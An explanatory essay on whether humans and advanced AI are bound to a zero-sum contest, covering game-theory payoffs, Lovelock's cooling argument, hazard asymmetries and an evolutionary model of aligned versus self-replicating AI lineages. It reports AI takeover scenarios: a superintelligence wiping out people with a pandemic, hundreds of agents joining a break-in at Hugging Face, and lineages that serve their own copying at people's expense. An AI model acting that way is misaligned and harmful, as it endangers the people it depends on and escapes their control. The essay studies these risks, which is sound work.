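# Can Humans and Advanced AI Avoid a Zero-Sum Outcome? Shared Fate, Separation and Settlement in Space

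## The argument and its terms

Humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share one planet. AI runs in data centres that take up land and use the same power grids, mines and factories that people use, and it relies on people to build, power and repair the machines. Several writers on the long-term risks of AI think this arrangement will shape how humans and AI get along. Some expect it to give them a common fate, while others expect a contest that one side must eventually lose. A few propose avoiding both outcomes by having humans, AI systems or both move into space, until neither side needs anything the other has.

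Their claims fit together into one argument:

1. While humans and AI share one planet, what happens to one largely decides what happens to the other.
2. With a fixed stock of resources and no way to leave, each side gains at the other's expense.
3. Separation, a state in which the two neither draw on the same resources nor can easily harm each other, removes both the common stock and the power to harm.
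4. So a diaspora, the dispersal of humans, AI systems or both from Earth to places where they live independently, is a condition for separate futures.

No single text states all four steps. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, comes nearest, with versions of steps 1, 3 and 4. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, defends steps 2 and 3, as does the economics writer Noah Smith in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes, and Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues for a version of step 3 in which an AI with its own industry off Earth has fewer motives for conflict. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across the board.)

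Parts of the argument, and of the case against it, also appear on their own. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast. One guest reasoned that a powerful AI would still rely on human infrastructure and so would die out if civilization collapsed, which is a version of step 1. Another expected superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, to create such abundance that zero-sum trade-offs would ease, which contradicts the fixed stock in step 2. On existential risk, about two thirds of the guests' root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, and only about a tenth concerned values. The four steps are also claims about causes and about what will happen, so evidence can count for or against them.

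### Two kinds of tie

A shared fate can be a positive or a negative tie. Two climbers on one rope have a positive tie, because each has a reason to keep the other from falling. Two heirs to one house have a negative tie, because whatever one gets, the other doesn't. People who write that humans and AI are "in this together" usually have a positive tie in mind, while people who write that the planet is too small for both have a negative one in mind.

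Dependence, one party's need for something that only the other supplies, is a positive tie. The novelist Samuel Butler guessed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would need them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn his guess into a model. Copies of one AI system share software and data centres, so a single failure can knock out many at once, and people do much of the restoring. If people restore the helpful systems first, being helpful is an advantage. That advantage disappears once AI can restore itself well enough, or once people stop distinguishing helpful systems from unhelpful ones. In the model, AI that depends entirely on people for restoration cannot drive them to extinction, because its own numbers fall along with theirs.

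Rivalry, meaning competition for something only one party can use at a time, is a negative tie. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) gives a one-line version of step 2, treating games between humans and AI as zero-sum whenever a resource such as energy is scarce. The power to harm is also a negative tie. People can switch an AI off, and a capable enough AI could attack people, so each is safer when the other is weaker.

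Step 1 is true on either reading, so it is easy to accept but not very informative. Only the negative ties lead to step 2. Both kinds of tie can also exist at once over the same object. For example, an AI may need people to run a power station and also want all of the station's output.

Separation would cut the positive ties between humans and AI along with the negative ones. A machine industry that maintains itself without supplies from Earth does not compete with people for Earth's land, but it also loses nothing if Earth's economy collapses. Much therefore depends on which ties are cut first. Lo and Zhao model what is probably the worst order, in which AI stops needing people while its self-directed activity continues to harm them. Under some conditions, the human population in their model dies out.

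### Zero-sum, exactly

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as zero-sum when one player's payoff is always the negative of the other's. A game whose payoffs always add up to 100 is equivalent, because subtracting 50 from each payoff makes them add up to zero without changing either player's preferences. A situation is positive-sum when some outcome leaves both sides better off than another available outcome.

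In this example, humans and AI both want a stock of 100 units of something, such as sunlit land. Each side can claim a little or a lot. The first number in each cell is what humans get, and the second is what AI gets.

| Pure division | AI claims a little | AI claims a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Humans claim a little | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Humans claim a lot | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 100, so no outcome is better for both sides than any other, and the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. Step 2 describes this situation. A fixed amount of land does not always produce it, because the payoffs measure what each side values. They match the amount of land each side gets only if both sides want every unit equally. If humans prefer river valleys and AI prefers deserts, a swap can benefit both even though the total amount of land stays the same.

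One cell changes if two large claims lead to a fight that destroys 30 units and gives each side an even chance of taking the remaining 70. Each side can then expect 35.

| Prisoner's dilemma | AI claims a little | AI claims a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Humans claim a little | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Humans claim a lot | 70, 30 | 35, 35 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines this game by the order of four payoffs: the temptation to grab while the other holds back (70) beats the reward for mutual restraint (50), which beats the punishment for mutual grabbing (35), which beats what the lone restrained player gets (30). Whatever the other side does, claiming a lot pays better. So both do it, and both end up with 35 when they could have had 50. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the total drops from 100 to 70 in one corner. It is a game with a bad ending that both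 sides would pay to avoid. They would happily sign a contract for 50 each, if anyone could enforce it, but *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes humans and AI as living in "statelessness", with no third party to hold either to its word. (The numbers matter. If the fight destroyed more than 40 units, giving way would beat fighting back, and the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma.)

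One more cell changes if humans and AI who both hold back can work together and their joint work is worth so much that each ends up with 80.

| Assurance game | AI claims a little | AI claims a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Humans claim a little | 80, 80 | 30, 70 |
| Humans claim a lot | 70, 30 | 35, 35 |

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each player does better by holding back if the other holds back, and better by grabbing if the other grabs. The game has two equilibria, outcomes from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both grab. Which one comes about depends on trust. If humans think AI will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*) to them and grabbing is worth 70*q* + 35(1 − *q*). Holding back is worth more when *q* is above one third, so with these payoffs a modest amount of trust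 is enough.

Some formal models of relations between humans and AI use the assurance game. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes one equilibrium in which neither side attacks and another in which both do. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* also recommends the assurance game, but warns that the grounds for trust are currently missing, because even developers cannot read an AI's aims and an AI has no reason to believe that people are looking after its welfare.

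The tables also show the effect of each kind of tie. The 80 in the last table comes from a positive tie, the work that neither side could do alone. Without that work, the 80 falls back to 50, which restores the prisoner's dilemma. The switch happens at 70, when working together is worth no more than grabbing. So a partial separation that ends cooperation but leaves the land in dispute could turn a game with a peaceful equilibrium into one without. A complete separation would also remove the 70, because neither side would have anything within reach to grab.

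None of the three games includes the option of leaving, which step 2 rules out by assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, which gives both players a fixed payoff somewhere between punishment and reward. If that payoff is 40, grabbing is no longer the best response to every move, because against an opponent who grabs, leaving yields 40 and fighting yields 35. Mutual leaving then replaces mutual fighting as an equilibrium. In experiments by the social scientists Orbell and Dawes, people who could opt out earned more on average than people who could not. Still, 40 each is less than the 50 they would get by staying and cooperating, and the game assumes that nobody attacks a player who leaves.

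### A fight over 100 units

Dividing 100 units is zero-sum because each unit one side gains comes from the other, but a fight that destroys 30 of them is not zero-sum. Suppose AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning such a fight, and the winner takes the remaining 70 units. Fighting is then worth an average of 42 units to AI (0.6 × 70) and 28 to humans (0.4 × 70). Any division that gives AI more than 42 and less than 72 units, such as a 60–40 split, leaves both sides better off than fighting. This range is 30 units wide because a deal avoids the destruction of 30 units, and bargaining within it is again zero-sum.

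*The puzzle of war* does the same kind of calculation for a prize of 10 million gold pieces, where each army expects to spend at least 2 million and the stronger wins six times in ten. A deal must leave the stronger side at least 4 million and the weaker at least 2 million, and the remaining 4 million is open to bargaining. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, draws the general lesson that power affects who gets the better terms but does not by itself make war more or less likely. Wars happen anyway, for instance because one side misjudges the other's strength, or because of a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it.

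"Positive-sum" means that a better outcome for both sides exists, but that outcome may still leave the weaker side with very little. If AI would win 95 times in 100, humans can be sure only of a deal worth more than 3.5 units to them. If AI were certain to win and the fight destroyed a single unit, the bargaining range for humans would be from zero to one unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues similarly in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the possibility of gains from trade did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, or let Native Americans keep their land.

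### Necessary and sufficient

Calling a diaspora a "condition" for separate futures could mean that it is necessary, so that they cannot occur without it, or that it is sufficient, so that it would bring them about on its own. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient.

Whether the argument works also depends on what "separate futures" means. If it means only that either side could collapse and leave the other standing, then separation is necessary almost by definition. Most people who worry about AI want a stronger result, that neither side destroys or dispossesses the other, and separation may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

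The argument fails if humans and AI can live in peace on one planet, because separation would then be unnecessary. Steps 1 to 3 don't rule out such a peace. Step 3 claims that separation would end a rivalry, which doesn't show whether a treaty, a division of territory or an AI with modest wants would end it too. Step 4 therefore needs an extra premise, that only separation would end the rivalry. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* directly challenges that premise. It argues that agents with clashing goals, across species and among human groups, have frequently settled into equilibria short of catastrophe, and that there is no reason to expect different odds with AI. The historical claim is reasonable, but the extrapolation to AI is shakier, since few of those agents faced a rival better than them at nearly everything.

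The argument fails if separated parties would still fight, because separation would then not be sufficient to prevent conflict. Distance makes harm harder but not impossible, and a party that wants all the matter and energy it can reach will eventually extend its reach. Moving to Mars also would not improve the goals of a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended.

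### Who the two sides are

By late 2026, companies run large numbers of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. Lo and Zhao cite two cases from that year at OpenAI. In one, roughly 10,000 agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the other, roughly 1,200 agents were in a test of capabilities, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People still supply the chips, the power and much of the repair work. "More advanced AI" means systems that could run mines, factories and power stations without that help, up to and including superintelligence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports the conventional view that a superintelligence would simply take what it wanted.

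People often call such systems a species. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens dangerous AI agents to an invasive species, and six of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied argued that AI would make humans obsolete and succeed them. The comparison has some merit because AI models multiply when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power and money. Lo and Zhao point out that this is enough for natural selection, even if the models have no wish to reproduce.

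A species, in the ordinary sense, is a population of separate individuals that breed with one another and not with outsiders. AI systems fit this definition badly. Engineers can copy a model exactly, so 10,000 agents may all be copies of one model, with the same flaws and points of failure. They can also transfer abilities between firms' models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Two of the podcast guests worried about many systems joining into one large composite whose aims no designer chose, and it isn't obvious whether to count the result as one party or many.

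Companies decide which AI systems to run, fund and retire, and when a system gains land or electricity, the real beneficiary may be its owner. An apparent conflict between humans and AI could therefore be a conflict between two firms or two governments, each with its own AI systems.

AI systems don't have to share interests with one another either. Selection works through competition between lineages (families of systems descended from the same model), and a rival lineage is an obstacle just as a human competitor is. In Lo and Zhao's model, some copies within a single lineage help people while others serve only their own replication. The Hugging Face break-in shows that hundreds of agents can act together against outsiders, though some 500 agents in the same test took no part in it.

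The payoff tables assume two players, "humans" and "AI", each acting as one. This greatly simplifies both sides, since a diaspora might separate mixed communities from each other rather than humans from AI. People and AI systems in a Mars settlement might depend on each other and have more in common with each other than with their own kind on Earth.

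## Shared dangers on one planet

Humans and AI share a planet, so a single disaster could strike both. In *Novacene* (2019), the British chemist James Lovelock used that fact to argue for peace between them. Lovelock was famous for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps Earth habitable. He expected intelligent machines to design their own successors, and he called them "cyborgs", although they would have no flesh.

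### Why Lovelock expected peace

An extract from the book, reprinted in *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), contains most of the argument:

1. The Sun gives off more heat as it ages, which in the long run threatens everything on Earth.
2. Earth has stayed cool because plants on land and in the sea keep taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. Electronic beings could in theory stand perhaps 200°C, but above about 50°C an ocean planet destroys whatever is on it. Machines and living things therefore have almost the same upper limit here.
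4. Machines will need a cool Earth, and they will see that organic life is the available means of cooling it.
5. Out of self-interest, they will preserve the living world, and people with it.

Lovelock concluded that a war between humans and machines was very unlikely. He wrote in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) that "Gaia will keep the peace".

Step 3 depends on water. Warm seas release water vapour, the vapour traps heat, and the heat evaporates more of the sea. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract, Lovelock expected this loop to run away once the sea surface reached the 40s Celsius, and to end in steam so hot and dense that it dissolves rock. He put the limit for any kind of life, silicon included, at 47°C.

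Lovelock took the figure of 47°C from weather maps of the summer of 2018, where it was the temperature on an extremely hot afternoon and close to the most that people can bear. He supported it with wartime experiments in which he and a colleague burned their own skin. He then applied it to the average temperature of the whole planet, which is now about 15°C. But the heat tolerance of skin has no bearing on the temperature at which runaway evaporation of the oceans would begin, so only the vapour feedback loop supports a limit for machines. He also thought an average of 47°C very unlikely in the imaginable future, though he guessed that a tipping point might lie nearer 30°C.

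Later research changes the number but does little to weaken the argument. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) covers a paper that puts the upper temperature limit for land plants at 338 K (about 65°C), because one grass survives at that temperature in geothermal ground with the help of a fungus. Complex life on land might then last until the runaway greenhouse effect, when plants and machines would still reach their limit together.

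Steps 4 and 5 are the weak ones, because Earth could stay cool without life. Lovelock himself suggested that machines might cover large areas with mirrors (Powell, 2019, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*), and machines that could do that would have less use for forests. Tom Chivers, who reviewed Lovelock's book for UnHerd, asked why such powerful machines would not clear away the warm atmosphere.

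A living Earth need not include people, either. Meehan Crist pointed out in the London Review of Books that it is not clear that Gaia needs humans to control the climate. Plants and plankton cool the planet, which people are currently heating. Lovelock's answer, in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, was that people contribute intelligence to the system. But he also expected machines to become thousands of times more intelligent than people, which weakens that answer.

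The Sun will take several hundred million years to overheat Earth, and Lovelock told Discover that beings who think 10,000 times faster than people may not worry about anything so distant. The peace he described is closer to a long truce than to a permanently shared fate. He wrote that machines would need the organic world "initially at least", but might later replace plants with electronic light collectors or leave for Mars. He thought organic Gaia would probably die in the end.

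### Hazard by hazard

A disaster on a shared planet need not harm humans and AI equally. A gas leak in a block of flats, for example, can kill the tenants and leave their laptops running. Extreme overheating would destroy everything on the planet, but most other disasters are more selective. The table below compares only direct damage and excludes what AI loses when the people who work for it are gone. "Hardened machines" are future systems on scattered sites that generate their own power and do their own repairs.

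| Hazard | People | Today's AI | Hardened machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Severe | Severe | Partial |
| Engineered pandemic | Severe | None | None |
| Severe warming | Severe | Outages, higher costs | Slight |
| Large solar storm | Slight | Severe | Moderate |
| Long grid collapse | Severe | Severe, but reversible | None |
| Loss of oxygen | Fatal | Loss of much power | None |
| Loss of farmland | Severe | None | None |

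**Nuclear war** is the clearest shared danger. Garrett suggests that AI in weapons systems could escalate a conflict into a thermonuclear war that ends both biological and artificial civilization. Blast and fire would destroy data centres, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion would damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Much smaller weapons have already damaged data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). University of the Built Environment's *‘The cloud is physical’* reports security experts' view that such buildings can keep out intruders but not missiles. Humans would suffer more than machines from the later effects of a nuclear war. If soot dimmed the Sun and harvests failed, people would starve, while machines would lose only some solar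 power.

An **engineered pandemic** would directly harm people but not AI, since a biological virus cannot infect a server. Garrett names it as one way a superintelligence could quickly eliminate the civilization that built it. The machine counterpart would be a software fault that spreads through every copy of a model but leaves people physically unhurt.

**Severe warming** harms people through heat, floods and failed crops, and data centres mainly by straining their cooling. First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) recounts how cooling failures shut down Google and Oracle facilities for hours when London passed 40°C in July 2022. Operators can buy bigger chillers or build further north, so the problem for machines is largely one of money. The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025) puts the extra cost at $81 billion a year by 2035. By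 comparison, the largest operators committed at least $750 billion to data centres in roughly the first half of 2026. Only warming on the scale Lovelock feared would destroy both people and machines.

A **large solar storm** harms machines more than people. The atmosphere and Earth's magnetic field protect people on the ground, who would suffer mostly from blackouts. The storm drives currents through long power lines and can wreck the transformers at their ends. In March 1989, a storm blacked out the province of Quebec for about nine hours. Machines with a power source on site would avoid the worst of this, although their satellites and long cables would remain exposed.

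In a **long grid collapse**, people lose pumped water, refrigeration and hospitals, and data centres shut down when their generators run out of fuel. An AI can survive this for much longer than a person can. A trained model is a very large file of numbers that can sit on a disk without power for years until somebody switches the machines back on, while a person who goes a fortnight without water will die.

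Lovelock called **oxygen** a nuisance for machines, presumably because it corrodes them. Without it, people would die in minutes. Today's AI would lose the power it gets from gas turbines and diesel generators, which need oxygen to burn fuel, but not the power from nuclear reactors and solar panels. This danger is remote, because the air holds enough oxygen to stay breathable for a very long time even without plants. **Loss of farmland** could come far sooner, and it would starve people without damaging computer chips.

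### How hardy data centres are now

Two companies that sell climate-risk data published global estimates of the risk to data centres in June 2026. XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) covers 2,595 planned sites and rates 154 of them, about 6 per cent, as high risk if their owners build to a low standard. "High risk" means that the modelled yearly damage is at least 1 per cent of the cost of replacing the building, excluding the servers inside. First Street's figures are much higher, with 54 per cent of existing capacity facing chronic heat or drought and 79 per cent exposed to flood, wind or wildfire. The results differ mostly because XDI estimates the damage to each building, while First Street counts all the capacity in a metropolitan market as exposed if the market as a whole passes a threshold.

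Sturdier construction reduces the risk more in some regions than in others. In South East Asia, building to the advanced standard cuts the share of sites that XDI rates as high-risk from 20 to 11 per cent, but in the French region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine, every planned site remains at high risk even when built to that standard.

XDI modelled a hypothetical set of data centres across Europe and found that their risk of disruption rose tenfold once the model included failures in surrounding systems such as electricity, water, telecommunications and transport. First Street similarly notes that backup equipment needs fuel and water from outside, so it tends to fail in the regional disasters for which operators bought it. For now, AI's physical infrastructure is weakest in the systems it shares with everyone else.

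Owners and governments have good reasons to change this. Fortune (2026) reported in June that severe weather is now the leading cause of loss among the American data centres that Zurich Insurance covers. After the drone strikes, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urged governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends mixing energy sources and spreading services over several places, but warns that signal delays and laws about where data may be kept can make spreading impractical. Machines may become less exposed to human disasters because people want reliable computers, without any AI seeking it.

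These estimates cover weather, damage and outages, but not how long data centres, let alone the factories that supply them, would keep running after a collapse that lasted years.

### Measuring shared fate

One simple measure of shared fate is the share of all catastrophe risk that would strike both parties. Let *B* be the chance of a catastrophe that strikes both, *H* the chance of one that strikes only humans, and *M* the chance of one that strikes only machines. If the chances are small enough to add up, then:

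shared fate = *B* / (*B* + *H* + *M*)

In this invented example, the chances out of 1,000 over the next century are 12 for nuclear war, 10 for an engineered pandemic, 6 for a long grid collapse (from a solar storm or any other cause), 4 for extreme warming, 4 for loss of farmland and 4 for a software fault that wrecks most AI systems. They add up to 40. Today, war, grid collapse and extreme warming would harm both humans and AI, since warming would cause the power and water supplies that AI needs to fail. *B* is therefore 22, and shared fate is 22/40, or 55 per cent.

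Suppose the machines have their own power and cooling, so that only war would still strike both them and humans. Suppose also that they are spread over three regions, each with a 70 per cent chance of destruction in a nuclear war. If those chances are independent, a war destroys all three regions with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, and the 12 chances of a shared catastrophe fall to about 4.

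| Machines | Both (*B*) | Humans only (*H*) | Machines only (*M*) | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 22 | 14 | 4 | 55% |
| Own power and cooling | 12 | 24 | 4 | 30% |
| Also spread over three regions | 4 | 32 | 4 | 10% |

A real war would probably hit the regions at the same time, so the last step would be smaller in practice. Sites off Earth would lower the figure again because, as Garrett argues, settlement spreads risk.

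The total danger to people is 36 chances in 1,000 in every row, so hardening the machines does people no direct harm. But it weakens a selfish reason for AI to help prevent disasters, because the danger that people and machines share falls from 22 chances in 1,000 to 4. Shared danger also becomes an unequal part of each side's total. In the last row, it makes up half of the remaining danger to machines but only a ninth of the danger to people.

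People aren't always worse off when the figure is high, or better off when it is low. A perfect defence against engineered viruses would remove 10 chances from the *H* column in the first row and raise shared fate from 55 to 73 per cent, without making anyone less safe. Protecting people from disasters that strike only them is therefore another way to keep the fates of humans and AI linked.

### While machines rely on human industry

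An obvious objection is that the count should include indirect damage. AI needs people to make its chips and run its power stations, so a pandemic that kills those workers eventually stops the machines too. If every human catastrophe also brings down AI, *H* falls to zero, *B* rises to 36, and shared fate is 90 per cent. On this view, the asymmetries in the hazard table hardly matter yet.

The reply is right about disasters that permanently destroy industry, but it applies to fewer disasters than it seems to. Servers usually last for several years, so AI could survive a shorter interruption to industry, even one that killed a great many people, provided somebody kept the power on. AI also relies on particular industries in particular places rather than on humanity as a whole. A famine could kill hundreds of millions of people in countries that make no chips or power equipment while barely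 affecting a data centre in Virginia.

AI's reliance on people may also be temporary. Garrett accepts that AI may need the support of a biological civilization but finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. He also sees a real possibility of superintelligence within a few decades, so on his view the reliance could end that soon. The timing matters because, as long as machines need human industry, shared fate in the example stays at 90 per cent, however well their owners protect and scatter them. If these hardened machines then learn to do the remaining work themselves, shared fate drops straight to 10 per cent, instead of the 55 per cent that today's exposed data centres would give.

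## Dependence on each other's work

Machines that need human industry will suffer from most human disasters, but they may still treat people badly. A tapeworm needs its host but makes it ill. Biologists have studied for decades why some partners that cannot live apart help each other while others do harm, and their answers can help us judge how much AI's need for people would protect people.

### A stake in the other side

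Fitness interdependence is the degree to which organisms raise or lower each other's success in passing on their genes. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* takes this definition from Athena Aktipis and colleagues (2018). Like the ties in step 1, it can be positive or negative, but success here is measured in offspring.

The biologist Gilbert Roberts gave the idea a formula in 2005. A party's stake, *s*, is the amount it gains for each unit that the other party gains. If helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other party *b*, helping pays for itself when

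*s* × *b* > *c*

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* illustrates the stake with two people who must work together for their livelihood. Suppose they are fishermen whose boat takes two to sail. One gives up 10 units to nurse the other through an illness, which saves the sick man 50. If the healthy man's stake is 0.3, he gets back 15 and gains 5 overall, without needing anything in return. *Cooperating to show that you care* points out that the partner only has to go on doing what it already does, and may not even know that the helper exists. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* draws an analogy between the formula and Hamilton's rule, the standard account of why animals help their relatives, which has genetic relatedness in place of the stake.

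A party with a negative stake gains when the other party loses. At *s* = −0.3, destroying 50 units of the other party's welfare is worth 15 units to it, so it benefits overall whenever doing the damage takes less than 15 units of its own welfare.

On this account, an AI that needs people has a positive stake in them and should help them. But AI lineages compete with each other. Suppose one of two lineages spends 10 units on making people more prosperous, and those people then build more power stations, which are worth 15 units to each lineage. The helpful lineage gains a net 5 units and the idle one gains 15, so the idle one spreads faster. A benefit that reaches every lineage equally cannot make helpful lineages outcompete the rest, however much they all need people. Lo and Zhao build their model around this difficulty.

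### Parasites with nowhere else to go

Dependence can mean needing a host or needing one particular host, and experiments on microbes have separated the two. A parasite or symbiont (an organism that lives in or on another) spreads vertically when it passes from a host to the host's offspring, and horizontally when it infects unrelated hosts. A parasite that can only spread vertically cannot outlast a host that has no offspring.

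Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) forced bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, to spread only from an infected bacterium to its descendants. The viruses evolved to do less harm, and they also lost the ability to infect new cells. Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, studied algae that live inside jellyfish as helpful partners and mostly reach new hosts through the seawater. They let the algae pass only from parent to offspring in one treatment, and only by infection in the other. The infectious algae multiplied faster inside their hosts and left them at a higher rate, while the jellyfish grew less and reproduced less. The shift toward parasitism was limited because harming the hosts also harmed the algae to some extent.

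The algae in both treatments needed jellyfish, but only those that depended on the survival of one particular jellyfish lineage continued to do their hosts little harm. An AI system that could copy itself to new data centres, or find new customers after ruining the old ones, would be in the same position as the infectious algae, even if it could not run for a day without human technicians.

*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) reports a larger experiment with more mixed results. The researchers grew a virus with its bacterial host through 20 daily transfers. At each transfer, fresh uninfected bacteria made up 0, 1, 50 or 100 per cent of the starting hosts, with 18 parallel populations for each level. The original virus made its host grow faster in these conditions. Infected bacteria from the populations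 with some newcomers ended up growing fastest, although the usual theory predicts that a steady supply of new hosts would erode the virus's benefit. But when Shapiro and colleagues put the same evolved viruses into the original strain of bacteria, which had not evolved alongside them, the viruses no longer helped and the bacteria did worse.

So a partnership can improve for its members while getting worse for everyone else. The parallel with AI is loose but relevant when an AI system depends on the staff of one company and the voters of one country.

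Time alone doesn't make a partner less harmful either. Ebert and Bull (2008) report that almost any level of harm can evolve if its advantages to the parasite outweigh its disadvantages, so biologists have dropped their earlier expectation that new diseases would become mild as parasite and host adapted to each other. They also report that a microbe can become dangerous again when the conditions that made it mild end. Researchers made many live vaccines by growing a dangerous microbe in laboratory culture until it grew poorly in people. If such a strain can spread from person to person again, it can evolve back into a dangerous form, and the oral polio vaccine has caused several local epidemics in this way.

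Host defences also affect how harmful a pathogen becomes. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild, 2023) models a pathogen and a host that both evolve. A host that clears infections faster leaves the pathogen less time, which can favour pathogens that exploit the host harder. Over much of the model's range there is a tipping point. If both sides start out mild, each becomes milder in response to the other, but if either starts out aggressive enough, both escalate. Even when every child of an infected parent inherits the infection, the stable outcome (where one exists) is harsher than it would be with no inheritance. This result holds even though the model assumes that a pathogen can pass to offspring without harming the parent, which should favour mildness.

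### How helpful would selection make AI?

Lo and Zhao's model applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Each individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same inherited pattern of behaviour form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Each instance either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or puts them all into making more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour.

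Each generation has a probability *p* of a shock, a shared failure that hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how well they tell the two apart. The lineage may also be able to restore itself to some extent.

Natural selection in the model favours the lineage with the highest compound growth over many generations. A lineage that doubles nine times and then vanishes in the tenth generation ends with nothing, so it can pay to give up some growth in good times for protection in bad ones. Being helpful is a form of insurance, and people are the insurers. If they offer rescue but no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

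*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1)

where *k* is the lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by people's capacity, and *f* cannot go below 0 or above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. It rises when shocks are common and falls when helping is expensive. The second subtracts for rescues that go to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for whatever the lineage can repair on its own.

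The table applies the formula to a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of helping.

| People's accuracy (*s*) | AI's own repair capacity (*k*) | Aligned share (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.05 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

In the top row, the AI depends completely on people who never make a mistake, yet selection favours helping only a fifth of the time. The last row is more worrying, because an AI that is a quarter as good as people at repairing itself still needs them heavily but has no incentive to help.

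### Enough for AI, too little for people

Nothing in that calculation refers to what people need. Lo and Zhao bring that in with a second equation:

human growth = *g* + *E* × [*f* × *G* − (1 − *f*) × *D*]

Here *g* is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, *G* is the good that aligned activity does and *D* the damage that self-directed activity does. *E*, the exposure, is the weight of AI's influence, and it rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. When AI is scarce, *E* is small and people grow in number whatever AI does. If exposure can rise without limit, *g* eventually stops mattering, and people survive only if the part in square brackets is positive, which requires

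*f* > *D*/(*G* + *D*)

(The threshold is somewhat lower if exposure levels off instead.) When helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does damage, the aligned share has to exceed one third. At the 15 per cent in the third row of the table, people survive only if helpful activity does more than five and a half times as much good as the rest does damage. Otherwise the human population shrinks towards zero, provided AI can outgrow it without human repairs. The two thresholds differ because selection favours only as much insurance as benefits the lineage.

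In the model, AI that depends completely on people for repairs does not drive them to extinction, but this dependence protects people less than it might seem. In one simulation, AI multiplied and people declined until they could no longer repair the damage from shocks. The AI population then collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again.

With partial dependence, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same parameters and starting populations. In one, five shocks struck AI during the first human generation, and people had time to multiply, which increased their capacity for repairs and so the reward for helping them. In the other, only one shock struck. AI grew too fast, people started to decline, and the incentive to help them disappeared. Across 1,000 runs with random shocks, people came out ahead in 52 per cent.

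Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. The aligned share was high enough for people in only 2.4 per cent of them, even though they assumed that AI could not repair itself. Together, more frequent shocks, better judgement, help that took fewer resources to give and a lower threshold raised the figure to 99.7 per cent. These percentages are fractions of an assumed range, not odds of survival, but they suggest that the result does not depend on any single assumption.

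It depends more on how people reward help. The figures above assume that people rescue helpful AI after failures and otherwise give it nothing extra. When people also reward the instances they judge helpful with a fifth of a normal generation's output, the 2.4 per cent becomes 36.4 per cent. If the extra reward for helping makes up for everything an instance gives up to help, selection favours complete alignment. Customers already pay AI companies for useful work, so the model's results may be too pessimistic for the present, provided that customers are paying for real help and not the appearance of it.

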